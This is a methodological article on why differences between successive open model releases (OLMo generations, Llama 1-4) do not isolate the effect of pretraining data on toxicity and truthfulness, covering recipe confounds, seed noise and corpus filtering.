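# What comparisons between successive open language models can and cannot show about the effects of pretraining data on safety

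## The model releases and what changed between them

Open language models are text-generating systems that anyone can download and run. Developers release them in successive generations: the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has released OLMo, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and Meta four numbered versions of Llama. Because the older models stay available, researchers can give the same prompts to several generations and compare the results. Many do so to learn how pretraining data, the very large body of text from which a model first learns, affects toxicity, truthfulness, the refusal of dangerous requests and other safety-related behaviour.

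Suppose a researcher gives two open language models, one from 2023 and one from 2025, the opening words of several thousand sentences. She scores the continuations with an automatic classifier and finds fewer toxic ones from the newer model. Its developer has described carefully filtering the training text, so she credits the cleaner data. She has made a release comparison, meaning that she measured the same behaviour in two published models of different generations and drew a conclusion from the difference. Her measurement may be sound, but her conclusion is about a data effect, which is the change in a model's behaviour that would follow from changing only its pretraining data. Meta's report on Llama 2 lists toxicity scores for Llama 1 and Llama 2 side by side, and readers could draw the same inference from them. Whether that inference is justified depends first on how much else the developers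 changed between the two releases.

### How developers build and publish a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model reads text in pieces called tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token better. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, reports that pretraining takes 90 to 95 per cent of the training computation. OLMo 2's pretraining mix holds about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95 per cent of them derived from the web. The rest come from code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles. A claim about the pretraining data of such a model is therefore mostly a claim about how its developers chose and filtered web pages.

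Midtraining is a short late stage of training on selected data, and in OLMo 2 it takes the remaining 5 to 10 per cent of the computation. Ai2 steadily lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to zero while the model trains on the best web pages, papers, question-and-answer threads and synthetic mathematics problems, along with some instruction data. It runs this stage several times from the same starting point, with the documents in different orders, and averages the resulting weights. The 7B model, which has seven billion weights, had three runs of 50 billion tokens each. The 13B and 32B models each had three runs of 100 billion tokens and a fourth of 300 billion.

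These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave as an assistant. Anyone describing the effect of "the data" on a base model has to decide whether to include midtraining data, because this last few per cent of the text differs in kind from the rest and comes just before the weights are final.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next, in preference training, developers train the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that it learns to favour the better kind. They commonly use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. These rewards are called verifiable when a program can check the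 answer, as with a sum. Developers train refusals largely during post-training, and assistants from different generations differ in their post-training as well as in their pretraining data.

All these stages depend on a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads and predicts. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary keeps more words whole instead of breaking them into fragments, so the amount of text in a trillion tokens depends on the tokenizer. In the OLMo 2 mix, a token averages about 5.7 bytes, or nine-tenths of a word. Decisions about data can also affect the tokenizer. Walsh and colleagues explain that the first OLMo tokenizer contains special entries that stand in for telephone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, which Ai2 had masked in the corpus to protect privacy. When Ai2 moved to a new tokenizer, it kept these entries because its older text sources still contain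 the masks.

Developers also differ in how much they release. For an open-weight model, they publish the trained weights, which outsiders can run and modify. For a fully open model, they also publish the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call this whole record the "model flow" in *Olmo 3*. For Olmo 3, they released both the exact pretraining mix and the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens from which they drew it.

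This difference is decisive for questions about data, because only someone who has the corpus can count the toxic documents in it, or change it and train again. A Google team has shown that retraining from the published record is feasible. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) report that they rebuilt the 7B model from scratch on Google's own chips and software, through pretraining and midtraining, and matched Ai2's results on held-out measures. Repeating the procedure with one deliberate change to the corpus would produce a controlled training run, a model that differs in a single respect from the one it is compared with.

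The obstacle is cost. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors from the start of training to evaluation, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Prompting two existing models costs almost nothing by comparison, which largely explains why release comparisons are so common.

### Two lines of models

Many of these comparisons use two lines of releases. The first is fully open. It starts with Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI built for studying training, and continues with three generations of models from Ai2. The second is Meta's Llama models. Meta has published the weights for each generation but never a training corpus. The table below follows the developers' own accounts, which for Llama 4 are an announcement and a model card (a short data sheet that accompanies the weights). The architecture column gives the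 starting design for the first model in each line and the main changes for later models.

| Model | Corpus | Training tokens by size | Tokenizer | Architecture | Post-training | Data published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | The Pile; a parallel set of models on a deduplicated copy | About 0.3T at every size, 70M to 12B | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2,048-token context; rotary position encoding; attention and feed-forward layers side by side | None | All |
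| OLMo (2024) | Dolma | 7B: about 2.5T | GPT-NeoX-20B plus masking entries | No bias terms; SwiGLU activation; normalisation without learned parameters | Fine-tuning, DPO | All |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | OLMo 2 Mix 1124, then Dolmino Mix 1124 | 7B: 4.05T; 13B: 5.6T; 32B: 6.6T | New, from OpenAI's cl100k | 4,096-token context; new normalisation, placed after each layer; new position setting; grouped-query attention at 32B | Tülu 3 recipe: fine-tuning, DPO, verifiable rewards | All |
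| Olmo 3 (2025) | Dolma 3: separate mixes for pretraining, midtraining and long documents | 7B: about 6.1T; 32B: about 5.8T | Same as OLMo 2 | 8,192-token context; sliding-window attention in three of four layers | Three variants: Think, Instruct, RL-Zero | All |
| Llama 1 (2023) | Web text (82%), code, Wikipedia, books, papers, Stack Exchange | 7B, 13B: 1.0T; 33B, 65B: 1.4T | 32,000 entries | 2,048-token context; rotary position encoding; SwiGLU activation | None in the main release | Sources and shares only |
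| Llama 2 (2023) | New mix of public sources, without data from Meta's products | 2.0T at every size | Same as Llama 1 | 4,096-token context; grouped-query attention at 70B | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human preferences | None |
| Llama 3 (2024) | New mix of web text, code, mathematics and multilingual text | More than 15T at every size | 128,000 entries | 8,192-token context, later 128,000; grouped-query attention at every size | Fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO | None |
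| Llama 4 (2025) | Public and licensed data, plus posts and other data from Meta's products | Scout: about 40T; Maverick: about 22T | About 200,000 entries | Mixture of experts; image input | Light fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning, light DPO | None |

The Olmo 3 totals are sums over the stages that Ettinger and colleagues describe, including both of the 32B model's parallel midtraining runs. The OLMo 2 totals also include every midtraining run.

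None of the six steps from one row to the next within a line changes only the corpus, but some steps change much more than others. The step from Pythia to OLMo changes the developer and nearly everything else. Dolma replaces the Pile, the 7B model is trained on about eight times as many tokens as a Pythia model of similar size, and the activation function, normalisation and use of bias terms all differ. OLMo's developers also wrote their own code and made their own filtering choices. The tokenizer and the context length (the amount of text the model can take in at once) stay nearly the same. If OLMo 7B produces fewer toxic continuations than Pythia 6.9B, a researcher can mostly rule out the tokenizer as the cause, but not the other differences.

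The name "OLMo" is ambiguous, so two papers that report results for "OLMo 7B" may have tested different models. Ai2 released OLMo-0424 between the first version, in February 2024, and OLMo 2. OLMo-0424 had a better data mix, a context of 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, and a limit on certain values inside the attention layers.

OLMo 2 also changed several things at once. Ai2 took most of the new web text from DCLM, an outside dataset project, replaced the tokenizer, and reworked the normalisation to keep training stable. Walsh and colleagues tested the tokenizer change separately at small scale, training a 1B model with each tokenizer on 100 billion tokens of the same web text. The new tokenizer scored slightly higher on a set of standard question-answering tasks (60.6 against 59.8) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35.2 against 34.8). They did not compare toxicity in that experiment.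 They also removed documents with long runs of repeated word sequences, not because of their content but because such runs can cause sudden jumps in the training error. So even a difference caused by the new corpus need not be due to cleaner language.

The changes from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 were much smaller. Ettinger and colleagues kept the tokenizer and describe the hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, as largely identical. Both generations' reports give a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for the 7B model and 0.0006 for the 32B model, with about 4 million and 8 million tokens per training step, respectively. However, the context length in pretraining doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and three of every four layers now use sliding-window attention, in which a token can draw only on the 4,096 tokens before it. The last layer always uses the full context. A typical toxicity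 test uses a prompt of about a sentence, far shorter than the window, so the restriction has no direct effect during the test, though it could still have influenced the weights during training.

The amount of training also changed between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, in opposite directions at the two sizes both generations share. The 7B model went from about 4 trillion tokens to about 6.1 trillion, while the 32B model went from 6.6 trillion to about 5.8 trillion. If toxicity falls at both sizes, the quantity of text is a poor explanation, assuming that more training either always raises toxicity or always lowers it. The corpus then becomes a stronger candidate, although the longer context and the new attention pattern could also explain the change.

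The change in training data is one possible explanation, but it combines several changes. For Dolma 3, Ai2 used new tools to remove duplicates across the whole collection, added many academic PDFs, and adopted two new methods for deciding how much of each source to include and which documents to repeat. The midtraining mix now also contains reasoning traces, which are written-out chains of thought that prepare the model for post-training.

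Even this pair is less closely matched when the finished assistants are compared. OLMo 2 has a single Instruct line, whereas Olmo 3 has three variants. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct is the natural counterpart of the older assistant, but its fine-tuning data is new and includes examples made for calling external functions. Ai2 updated its 20 November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, on 12 December to introduce Olmo 3.1. The 3.1 version of Think 32B had a further 21 days of reinforcement learning, so differences between it and the original Think 32B do not come from pretraining.

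The changes between Llama releases are just as varied but much less documented. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, Meta kept the tokenizer, doubled the context length and, for the 7B model, doubled the number of training tokens. It listed the sources of Llama 1's corpus and their shares, but said little about Llama 2's corpus beyond that it was a new mix of publicly available text with none of Meta's user data. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tokenizer's vocabulary grew fourfold and the training text more than sevenfold, and Meta again did not publish the corpus. It described its filtering in general terms, but outsiders cannot check how much toxic text the filters removed or how much remained. They therefore have only Meta's word that Llama 3's data is cleaner than Llama 2's, and it is harder still to establish whether cleaner data caused the change in behaviour.

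Llama 4 models have no obvious counterparts in Llama 3. Llama 3 models are dense, which means that every weight takes part in processing every token. Llama 4 models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Scout, the smaller of the two released models, has 109 billion weights but uses only 17 billion at a time, so it is unclear whether to compare it with the 8B, 70B or 405B version of Llama 3. Llama 4's corpus also includes posts from Meta's own platforms, which Llama 2's left out. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had obtained some of Llama 4's benchmark results with specialised versions that it never released, and the public version did worse. Comparisons that rely on the announced scores may therefore not reflect the model that was released.

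### The newest open releases

As of 30 November 2026, Olmo 3, with its 3.1 update, is the latest numbered generation from Ai2. A late-November copy of Ai2's news list, which goes back to August, has no entry for an Olmo 4. Ai2 then began a week of four releases, which it describes as a suite of small language models, agents for research and web navigation, and a multimodal model. However, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents new training software for very large mixtures of experts as one of the systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". If that generation does use a mixture-of-experts design, the move to it will change the architecture far more than the move to Olmo 3 did.

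The small models are called Olmicro. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* places them in the tradition of Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU and accepts only 2,048 tokens. There are five fully open base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Comparing them with Pythia is no cleaner than comparing OLMo with Pythia was, for two reasons. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, which means they carry a running summary of the text forward, a design that builds on Ai2's earlier Olmo Hybrid. The number of pretraining tokens also rises with model size, from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion, whereas EleutherAI gave every Pythia model the same amount. Olmicro is useful for questions about data because pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so a university laboratory could do a controlled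 training run.

Meta has dropped the Llama name. Its first Muse model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without open weights, as Fortune noted at the time. Meta then released two open-weight models, Muse Glimmer, a dense 30B model, on 10 August and a version of Muse Spark on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion weights for the open version of Muse Spark, with 42 billion active at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* also describes both models as open-weight.

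Meta trained Glimmer on the outputs of a much larger "teacher" model, a method known as distillation, and on a mix of synthetic and human-written data in more than 100 languages, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). A distilled model can pick up its teacher's behaviors. If Glimmer is less toxic than an older Llama, the reason may be the text Meta selected for it or the teacher's earlier post-training.

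## Why the difference between two releases is not the effect of the data

Someone who only has to choose between two released models can go by the difference in their scores. If the newer model writes fewer toxic sentences, it is the better choice on that count, whatever the reason. A claim about the effect of the data is harder to support because it requires a comparison with a model that differs from one of the two only in its pretraining data, and nobody has trained that model.

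### The two missing models

Let Y(data, recipe) stand for a model's score on some safety test. The recipe is everything except the text itself: tokenizer, architecture, training settings, amount of training and, for an assistant, post-training. Data and recipe can each be old or new. A release comparison measures

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old).

The data effect is a different quantity, and it has two versions, depending on which recipe the developer holds fixed:

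Y(new, old) − Y(old, old) under the old recipe,

Y(new, new) − Y(old, new) under the new recipe.

Measuring the effect of the data requires a model trained on one generation's data with the other generation's recipe. Developers have little reason to train such a model at full size, and none is public for successive generations of Llama or OLMo.

The number of training tokens could count as part of the data or part of the recipe, since doubling it means more text and more computation. Here it counts as part of the recipe, so "new data" means text from the new mix, with the same number of tokens as the earlier release.

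The following invented numbers give the percentage of toxic continuations for all four combinations, as if someone had also trained the two missing models.

| Invented example | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 20 | 15 |
| New data | 24 | 17 |

Toxicity falls by 3 points between the two released models, from 20 per cent in the old one to 17 per cent in the new one. But the new data raises toxicity, by 4 points under the old recipe (from 20 to 24) and by 2 under the new one (from 15 to 17). The new recipe lowers toxicity by more than the new data raises it, so a researcher who saw only the two released models might well wrongly conclude that the new data had reduced toxicity.

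The two released scores put almost no limit on how wrong she could be. The missing Y(new, old) could be any percentage from 0 to 100, so the data effect under the old recipe could lie anywhere between −20 and +80 points. To narrow that range she needs to know something about the recipe, as this identity shows:

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] + [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)].

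The first bracket is the effect of the data under the old recipe, and the second is the effect of the recipe on a model with the new data. Reading the whole difference as a data effect assumes that the second bracket is zero. Knowing only the direction of the recipe's effect can also help. If separate experiments had shown that the new recipe never lowers toxicity, a fall of 3 points would mean that the new data had lowered it by at least 3. In the invented example that premise is false, because the new recipe lowers toxicity by 7 points on the new data.

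### Dividing the difference between data and recipe

Even all four scores don't determine how much of the 3-point fall is due to the data, because the split depends on which change is counted first. If the data changes first, the score goes from 20 to 24 and then to 17, which attributes +4 to the data and −7 to the recipe. If the recipe changes first, the score goes from 20 to 15 and then to 17, which attributes −5 to the recipe and +2 to the data. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to −3. They differ because the new data does less harm under the new recipe than under the old one. The gap between +4 and +2 measures this interaction between data and recipe.

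A common remedy is to average over the two orders, which gives +3 for the data and −6 for the recipe. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, and the shares still add up to the total. But +3 is not the effect of the new data under either recipe, and a developer about to train with the new recipe would want to know the effect under that one, which is +2. An average can also hide a change of sign. If the data raised toxicity by 6 points under one recipe and lowered it by 2 under the other, the average would be +2.

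More importantly, calculating the average also requires the two missing models. The number of missing models grows quickly as the analyst divides the recipe into more parts. With five components, such as data, tokenizer, token count, architecture and context length, there are 120 orders in which to change them and 32 combinations of old and new, only two of which exist as public models.

### Why a release is not a natural experiment

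Epidemiologists and economists face a similar gap, since they cannot run the same city or economy twice. Sometimes they can use a natural experiment, a change that nobody made for research but that still isolates a cause. In London in 1854, two companies piped water into the same streets, one from a stretch of the Thames fouled by sewage and the other from farther upstream. A household's supplier had little to do with anything else that might make its members ill, so the physician John Snow could attribute the difference in cholera deaths between their customers to the water.

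The equivalent for language models would be an accident, such as a storage fault that removes every forum post from a corpus. The developer might notice only after training and then train again with the posts restored and the recipe unchanged. The fault would not depend on the recipe or on anyone's plans for safety, so the difference between the two models would be an effect of the data, apart from random variation between runs.

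An ordinary new release is also a change that nobody made for research, but its corpus does not change independently of its training recipe. The developer chooses both for the same model, with the same aims and budget. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presents the new corpus and architecture as one set of changes to the Llama 1 approach. Sometimes one choice is the reason for another. As the previous section noted, Ai2 removed repetitive documents from OLMo 2's corpus because they made training unstable.

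Llama 2's developers made a filtering decision that matters more for safety: they chose not to remove toxic text from the corpus. Touvron and colleagues argue that a less filtered base model can do better at tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that filtering could accidentally delete text about some demographic groups. They also observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer fine-tuning examples to become reasonably safe. A developer who reasons this way filters lightly because strong safety training will follow. An outsider comparing several such assistants might find that light filtering goes with safe behaviour, and could easily mistake the effect of the safety training for an effect of the data.

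Comparing the generations at several sizes does not isolate the effect of the data, because the data and other factors change together at every size. The comparison is still a useful check, because if the new corpus has one consistent effect on toxicity, the difference between generations should be similar wherever the other changes are similar.

### Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the same tests

Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested the base models of Llama 1 and Llama 2 for toxicity and truthfulness at four sizes, so their results can be used to compare the two generations.

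The toxicity test used prompts from the dataset introduced in *ToxiGen* (2022), which contains more than 274,000 machine-generated sentences, both toxic and benign, that mention 13 minority groups. The hostility in the toxic sentences is mostly implicit. Each Llama model continued the prompts, at settings that made it nearly always choose the most likely next words, and a classifier marked each continuation as toxic or not. The headline score is the unweighted average of the 13 groups' percentages of toxic continuations.

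The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 classified the answers, one by whether they were true and the other by whether they were informative. The score is the percentage of answers classified as both true and informative, so higher is better, whereas on ToxiGen lower is better.

| Size, Llama 1 / Llama 2 | Training tokens | ToxiGen (%) | Change in points | TruthfulQA (%) | Change in points |
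|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B / 7B | 1.0T to 2.0T | 23.00 to 21.25 | −1.75 | 27.42 to 33.29 | +5.87 |
| 13B / 13B | 1.0T to 2.0T | 23.08 to 26.10 | +3.02 | 41.74 to 41.86 | +0.12 |
| 33B / 34B | 1.4T to 2.0T | 22.57 to 21.19 | −1.38 | 44.19 to 43.45 | −0.74 |
| 65B / 70B | 1.4T to 2.0T | 21.77 to 24.60 | +2.83 | 48.71 to 50.18 | +1.47 |

Comparing only the 7B models suggests that Llama 2 is less toxic and more truthful than Llama 1. Touvron and colleagues present this comparison first, reporting a relative decrease of 7.61 per cent in toxicity and a relative increase of 21.37 per cent in truthful and informative answers. The 13B models instead suggest that toxicity rose and truthfulness did not change.

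"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that toxicity rose from Llama 1 at 13B and 70B. It cautiously suggests that more pretraining data or a different mix may have caused the rises, and calls for further evidence. Either could plausibly explain a rise, but neither accounts for the falls at 7B and 34B, where the models were also trained on more text and the new mix.

The figures do not fit well with the suggestion that training on more text raised toxicity. The number of tokens doubled at 7B and 13B but grew by only 43 per cent at the two larger sizes, so if the suggestion were right, toxicity should have risen more in the smaller models. The average change was +0.6 points for the two smaller sizes and +0.7 for the two larger ones.

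The 7B and 13B models give the clearest evidence against the data having the same effect at every size. The documented changes from Llama 1 to Llama 2 are identical at these two sizes, and both Llama 2 models kept Llama 1's learning rate. If neither the effect of the data nor the effect of everything else depended on size, both scores would have changed by the same amount. Instead, one fell by 1.75 points and the other rose by 3.02, a difference of 4.77 points. The data could have had the same effect at both sizes only if something else in the recipe acted very differently at each, or if chance moved the scores a good deal.

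The 7B and 13B Llama 2 models share a corpus, a token count and a context length, yet their ToxiGen scores differ by 4.85 points, more than the gap between Llama 1 and Llama 2 at any size. The scores of the four Llama 1 models, by contrast, all lie within 1.3 points of one another.

### Could the effect depend on size?

Between releases, the ToxiGen score fell at the smallest model size, rose at the next, fell at the third and rose at the largest. An interaction between data and size is plausible in principle. A larger model can retain more of the rare material in its corpus, so a small amount of toxic text might affect it more. But that effect should grow or shrink steadily with size rather than alternate. Grouped-query attention, which lets a model share some of its attention computation to save memory, does not explain the pattern either, because only the two larger Llama 2 models use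 it and their scores moved in opposite directions.

At 13B, toxicity rose for 11 of the 13 groups, most of all for prompts about Native Americans (7.2 points), so the rise looks like a broad shift in how the model continues hostile text. At 7B, toxicity fell for 10 groups, but the overall improvement depends more heavily on one group, since more than a third of it comes from an 8.3-point fall for prompts about women. We cannot tell from either pattern whether the corpus was responsible.

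Meta had some of the models needed to separate the effect of the data from that of other changes. To justify Llama 2's longer context and new attention design, its researchers trained models that differed only in those features. They published these models' results for question answering, reading, mathematics and code, but no toxicity or truthfulness scores. They also reported that a classifier gave about 0.2 per cent of the English documents in Llama 2's corpus a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. They gave no such figure for Llama 1's corpus, so it is unclear which generation was trained on more toxic text. Outsiders cannot retest the 34B model, which Meta withheld because it had not had time to test it for harmful behaviour.

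### Chance in the choice of prompts

A test uses a limited number of prompts, and a different selection would have given somewhat different scores. The size of this error depends mainly on the number of prompts. Touvron and colleagues used a cleaned version of ToxiGen from *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023). Hosseini and colleagues started with about 10,000 sentences rated by human annotators and kept the 6,541 for which all annotators agreed on which group the sentence was about. Meta does not state how many prompts it used. The group percentages in its report fit a total between about 7,500 and 8,100, which would give nearly the same error as 6,541.

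For a proportion p from n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.23 and n at 6,541, this is about 0.5 percentage points for one model and 0.7 for the difference between two. The rises at 13B and 70B are about four standard errors, too large to attribute to the selection of prompts. The fall at 7B is a little over two standard errors and the fall at 34B a little under two, so the 34B result could easily be chance. The changes at 7B and 13B differ by 4.77 points, which is more than four standard errors. These figures are approximate because the prompts are not fully independent. The true error of a difference is probably smaller because all the models answered the same prompts, although the similarity of prompts about the same group would make it larger.

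TruthfulQA is a much smaller test, so its results are weaker evidence. With 817 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of 2.3 to 2.5 points. Only the 7B model's improvement of 5.87 points is large by comparison, at about two and a half standard errors, and since it is the largest of four differences, part of it could easily be due to chance. The average change over the four sizes is +1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Touvron and colleagues gave the most factual sources more weight in the new mix to increase knowledge and reduce invented answers. The scores are compatible with a small benefit from that choice at every size, and also with no benefit.

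### Chance in training

Chance enters through training as well as through the selection of prompts. Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in a random order, so the same recipe produces a slightly different model each time. This variation is called seed noise, after the number (the seed) that starts the random number generator. A released model is a single run, and we can't tell from its score alone whether that run was typical.

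The Pythia models can be used to measure how much models vary when trained on the same data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each with the same corpus, code and settings. They changed only the starting weights and the arrangement of documents in the batches. With the original models, this gave ten runs per size and fifty in all.

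Average accuracy on standard tests was fairly stable across runs. Only two runs, both at 410 million weights, fell more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and both had gone through sudden jumps in training error. A researcher who had only one of them would have had a poor idea of what the recipe normally produces.

The runs agreed much less on individual answers than on average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where two models would agree a quarter of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same option on about five questions in eight. Two models can therefore have nearly the same score and still disagree on many questions.

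Scores on tests of gender bias varied widely from seed to seed. Van der Wal and colleagues think this is because the tests are unreliable, some having few or badly written items, and not because the models differ in bias. An unreliable test can produce a difference in scores between two releases even if the models are equally biased. They did not test toxicity or truthfulness, and their largest model has about one-seventeenth as many weights as the smallest Llama.

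In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) provide the closest measurement for a model of Llama's size. They trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was between 0.2 and 1.1 points on most tests. It reached 2.15 on COPA, a reasoning test with only 100 questions, but stayed below 0.9 on tests with 5,000 questions or more.

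Madaan and colleagues kept the order of the documents fixed, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that this omits little of the noise. In that paper, a 300-million-weight model's prediction error had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the document order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together. Document order also affects controlled training runs, because changing the corpus necessarily changes the sequence of documents. Two runs with different data will therefore differ partly by chance, even if they start from identical weights.

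These measurements help in judging whether seed noise could explain the contradiction between Llama's 7B and 13B models. The contrast involves four separately trained models, so if seed noise gives each score a standard deviation of s, the contrast has a standard deviation of 2s. For 4.77 points to lie within two standard deviations, s must be at least 1.2 points, which is slightly above the highest value Madaan and colleagues found on their large tests. If toxicity scores are about as stable as scores on knowledge and reasoning, seed noise explains part of the contradiction but probably not all of it. If they vary as much as the bias scores in PolyPythias appear to, it could explain all of it. None of these studies measured seed noise on ToxiGen, so it is not known how much of the contradiction seed noise explains.

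Seed noise can also reverse the sign of a small effect in a controlled comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on synthetic data improves a 3B model. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, while the effect on each category of practical tasks kept the same sign. A single pair of runs would have been enough to find the sign of the effects on practical tasks, but could have shown the wrong sign for grammar.

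Few outsiders can afford to train a large model several times to measure how much results vary between runs, but they can estimate this variation more cheaply when the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1B models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different document orders, and compared the variation between runs with the variation between late checkpoints of a single run. Tests that varied more between runs also varied more between checkpoints, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for document order. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one 1B model's accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints, although the recipe did not change. A researcher comparing OLMo 2 with Olmo 3 could therefore score the last few dozen checkpoints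 of each on a toxicity test to see how much the result varies within a single run. Late checkpoints would not reveal whether the whole run was an outlier, like the two in PolyPythias. This check is impossible for Llama 1 and Llama 2 because Meta released only the final weights.

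## What changes when a whole corpus is replaced

Suppose a laboratory trained one of the missing models, using OLMo 2's recipe on the first OLMo's text, and repeated the run often enough to average out seed noise. The difference between this model and OLMo 2 would then be an effect of the data. It would show whether the new corpus as a whole made the model less toxic, but not which part of the change was responsible. The two corpora differ in their sources, in what their builders counted as good or offensive text, in how often they repeat a document, and in several other respects. Even a perfectly controlled swap changes all of these at once, but a developer deciding whether to filter out offensive pages needs to know the effect of that filter alone.

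### What the builders put in and left out

The corpora behind Pythia and the three OLMo generations draw their text from different sources. *The Pile* (2021), which describes Pythia's corpus, lists 22 sources, with 18 per cent of the bytes coming from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents version 1.6 of the corpus that Ai2 built for OLMo, in which Common Crawl supplies 85 per cent. The OLMo 2 mix relies even more on the web, while Dolma 3 adds academic PDFs. Dolma also contains 377 million Reddit posts and comments, and it leaves out Books3, a collection of books in the Pile that is the subject of copyright cases. If OLMo turned out more toxic than Pythia, the extra web pages, the Reddit posts and the missing books would all be possible explanations.

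All these developers say they filter for quality, but they mean different things by it. The Pile used a classifier to discard web pages that did not resemble WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Soldaini and colleagues chose fixed rules instead of a classifier for Dolma. Rules on features such as length and repetition marked 15 per cent of the characters for removal, and a rule against paragraphs that do not end in punctuation marked 23 per cent. OLMo 2 takes most of its web text from DCLM. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that DCLM's builders used a popular post-training dataset as their example of a good page. Such a filter favours pages that read like an assistant's answers, so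 the OLMo 2 base model could have picked up some of an assistant's manner from ordinary web pages, without anyone having filtered for safety.

The Pile's builders did not filter for toxicity. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers on a public set of rated comments, one for hateful language and one for sexual content, and deleted every web sentence that scored above a threshold. They also dropped Reddit posts marked as adult and everything from 26,123 banned or adult communities. On the web pages, a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent. Small test models generally did better on standard benchmarks with the stricter threshold of 0.0004. Ai2 nevertheless chose 0.4, because the quality, toxicity and duplicate filters removed mostly different text, and with the stricter threshold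 they would together have left less than the 2 to 3 trillion tokens it wanted. The amount of offensive text in Dolma therefore depends partly on how long Ai2 planned to train, which is another reason why corpus and recipe do not vary independently. When Ai2 switched to DCLM's pages for OLMo 2, DCLM's rules replaced this sentence filter for most of the web text.

Duplicates are harder to describe because developers both remove and add them. The Pile's builders removed near-identical web pages but repeated the sources they valued, so one pass through the 825 GiB corpus covers 1,254 GiB of text. Ai2 removed pages with the same web address from Dolma (53 per cent of documents), then identical documents (15 per cent of those left), and finally repeated paragraphs. Like the Pile, Dolma 3 combines deduplication with deliberate repetition. A developer can accurately call such a corpus deduplicated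 even while training the model on favoured documents several times.

In Dolma, Ai2 masked personal information, such as email addresses, in documents with five or fewer instances, and deleted documents with more. Masking affected 0.02 per cent of documents and deletion 0.001 per cent. Soldaini and colleagues found that the choice between masking and deleting made no difference to benchmark scores, as one would expect when so few documents were affected. The choice could still matter for privacy, since benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning don't measure whether a model recites someone's telephone number.

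Synthetic text has grown the most conspicuously, though even the Pile contains some. Nearly 1 per cent of its documents consist of computer-generated mathematics exercises cut to exactly 8,194 characters. Ai2 later added synthetic mathematics and reasoning traces in midtraining. Other language models generated some of this text, so a base model could pick up their habits, including how they decline requests.

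### Counting what a corpus contains

A corpus's rules give only a rough idea of its contents. When the corpus is public, researchers can count the contents directly. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did this for ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?*. They searched for toxic language with a list of offensive terms and, separately, with a classifier that they trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter and applied to each sentence. With either method, they counted a whole document as toxic if it had a single hit.

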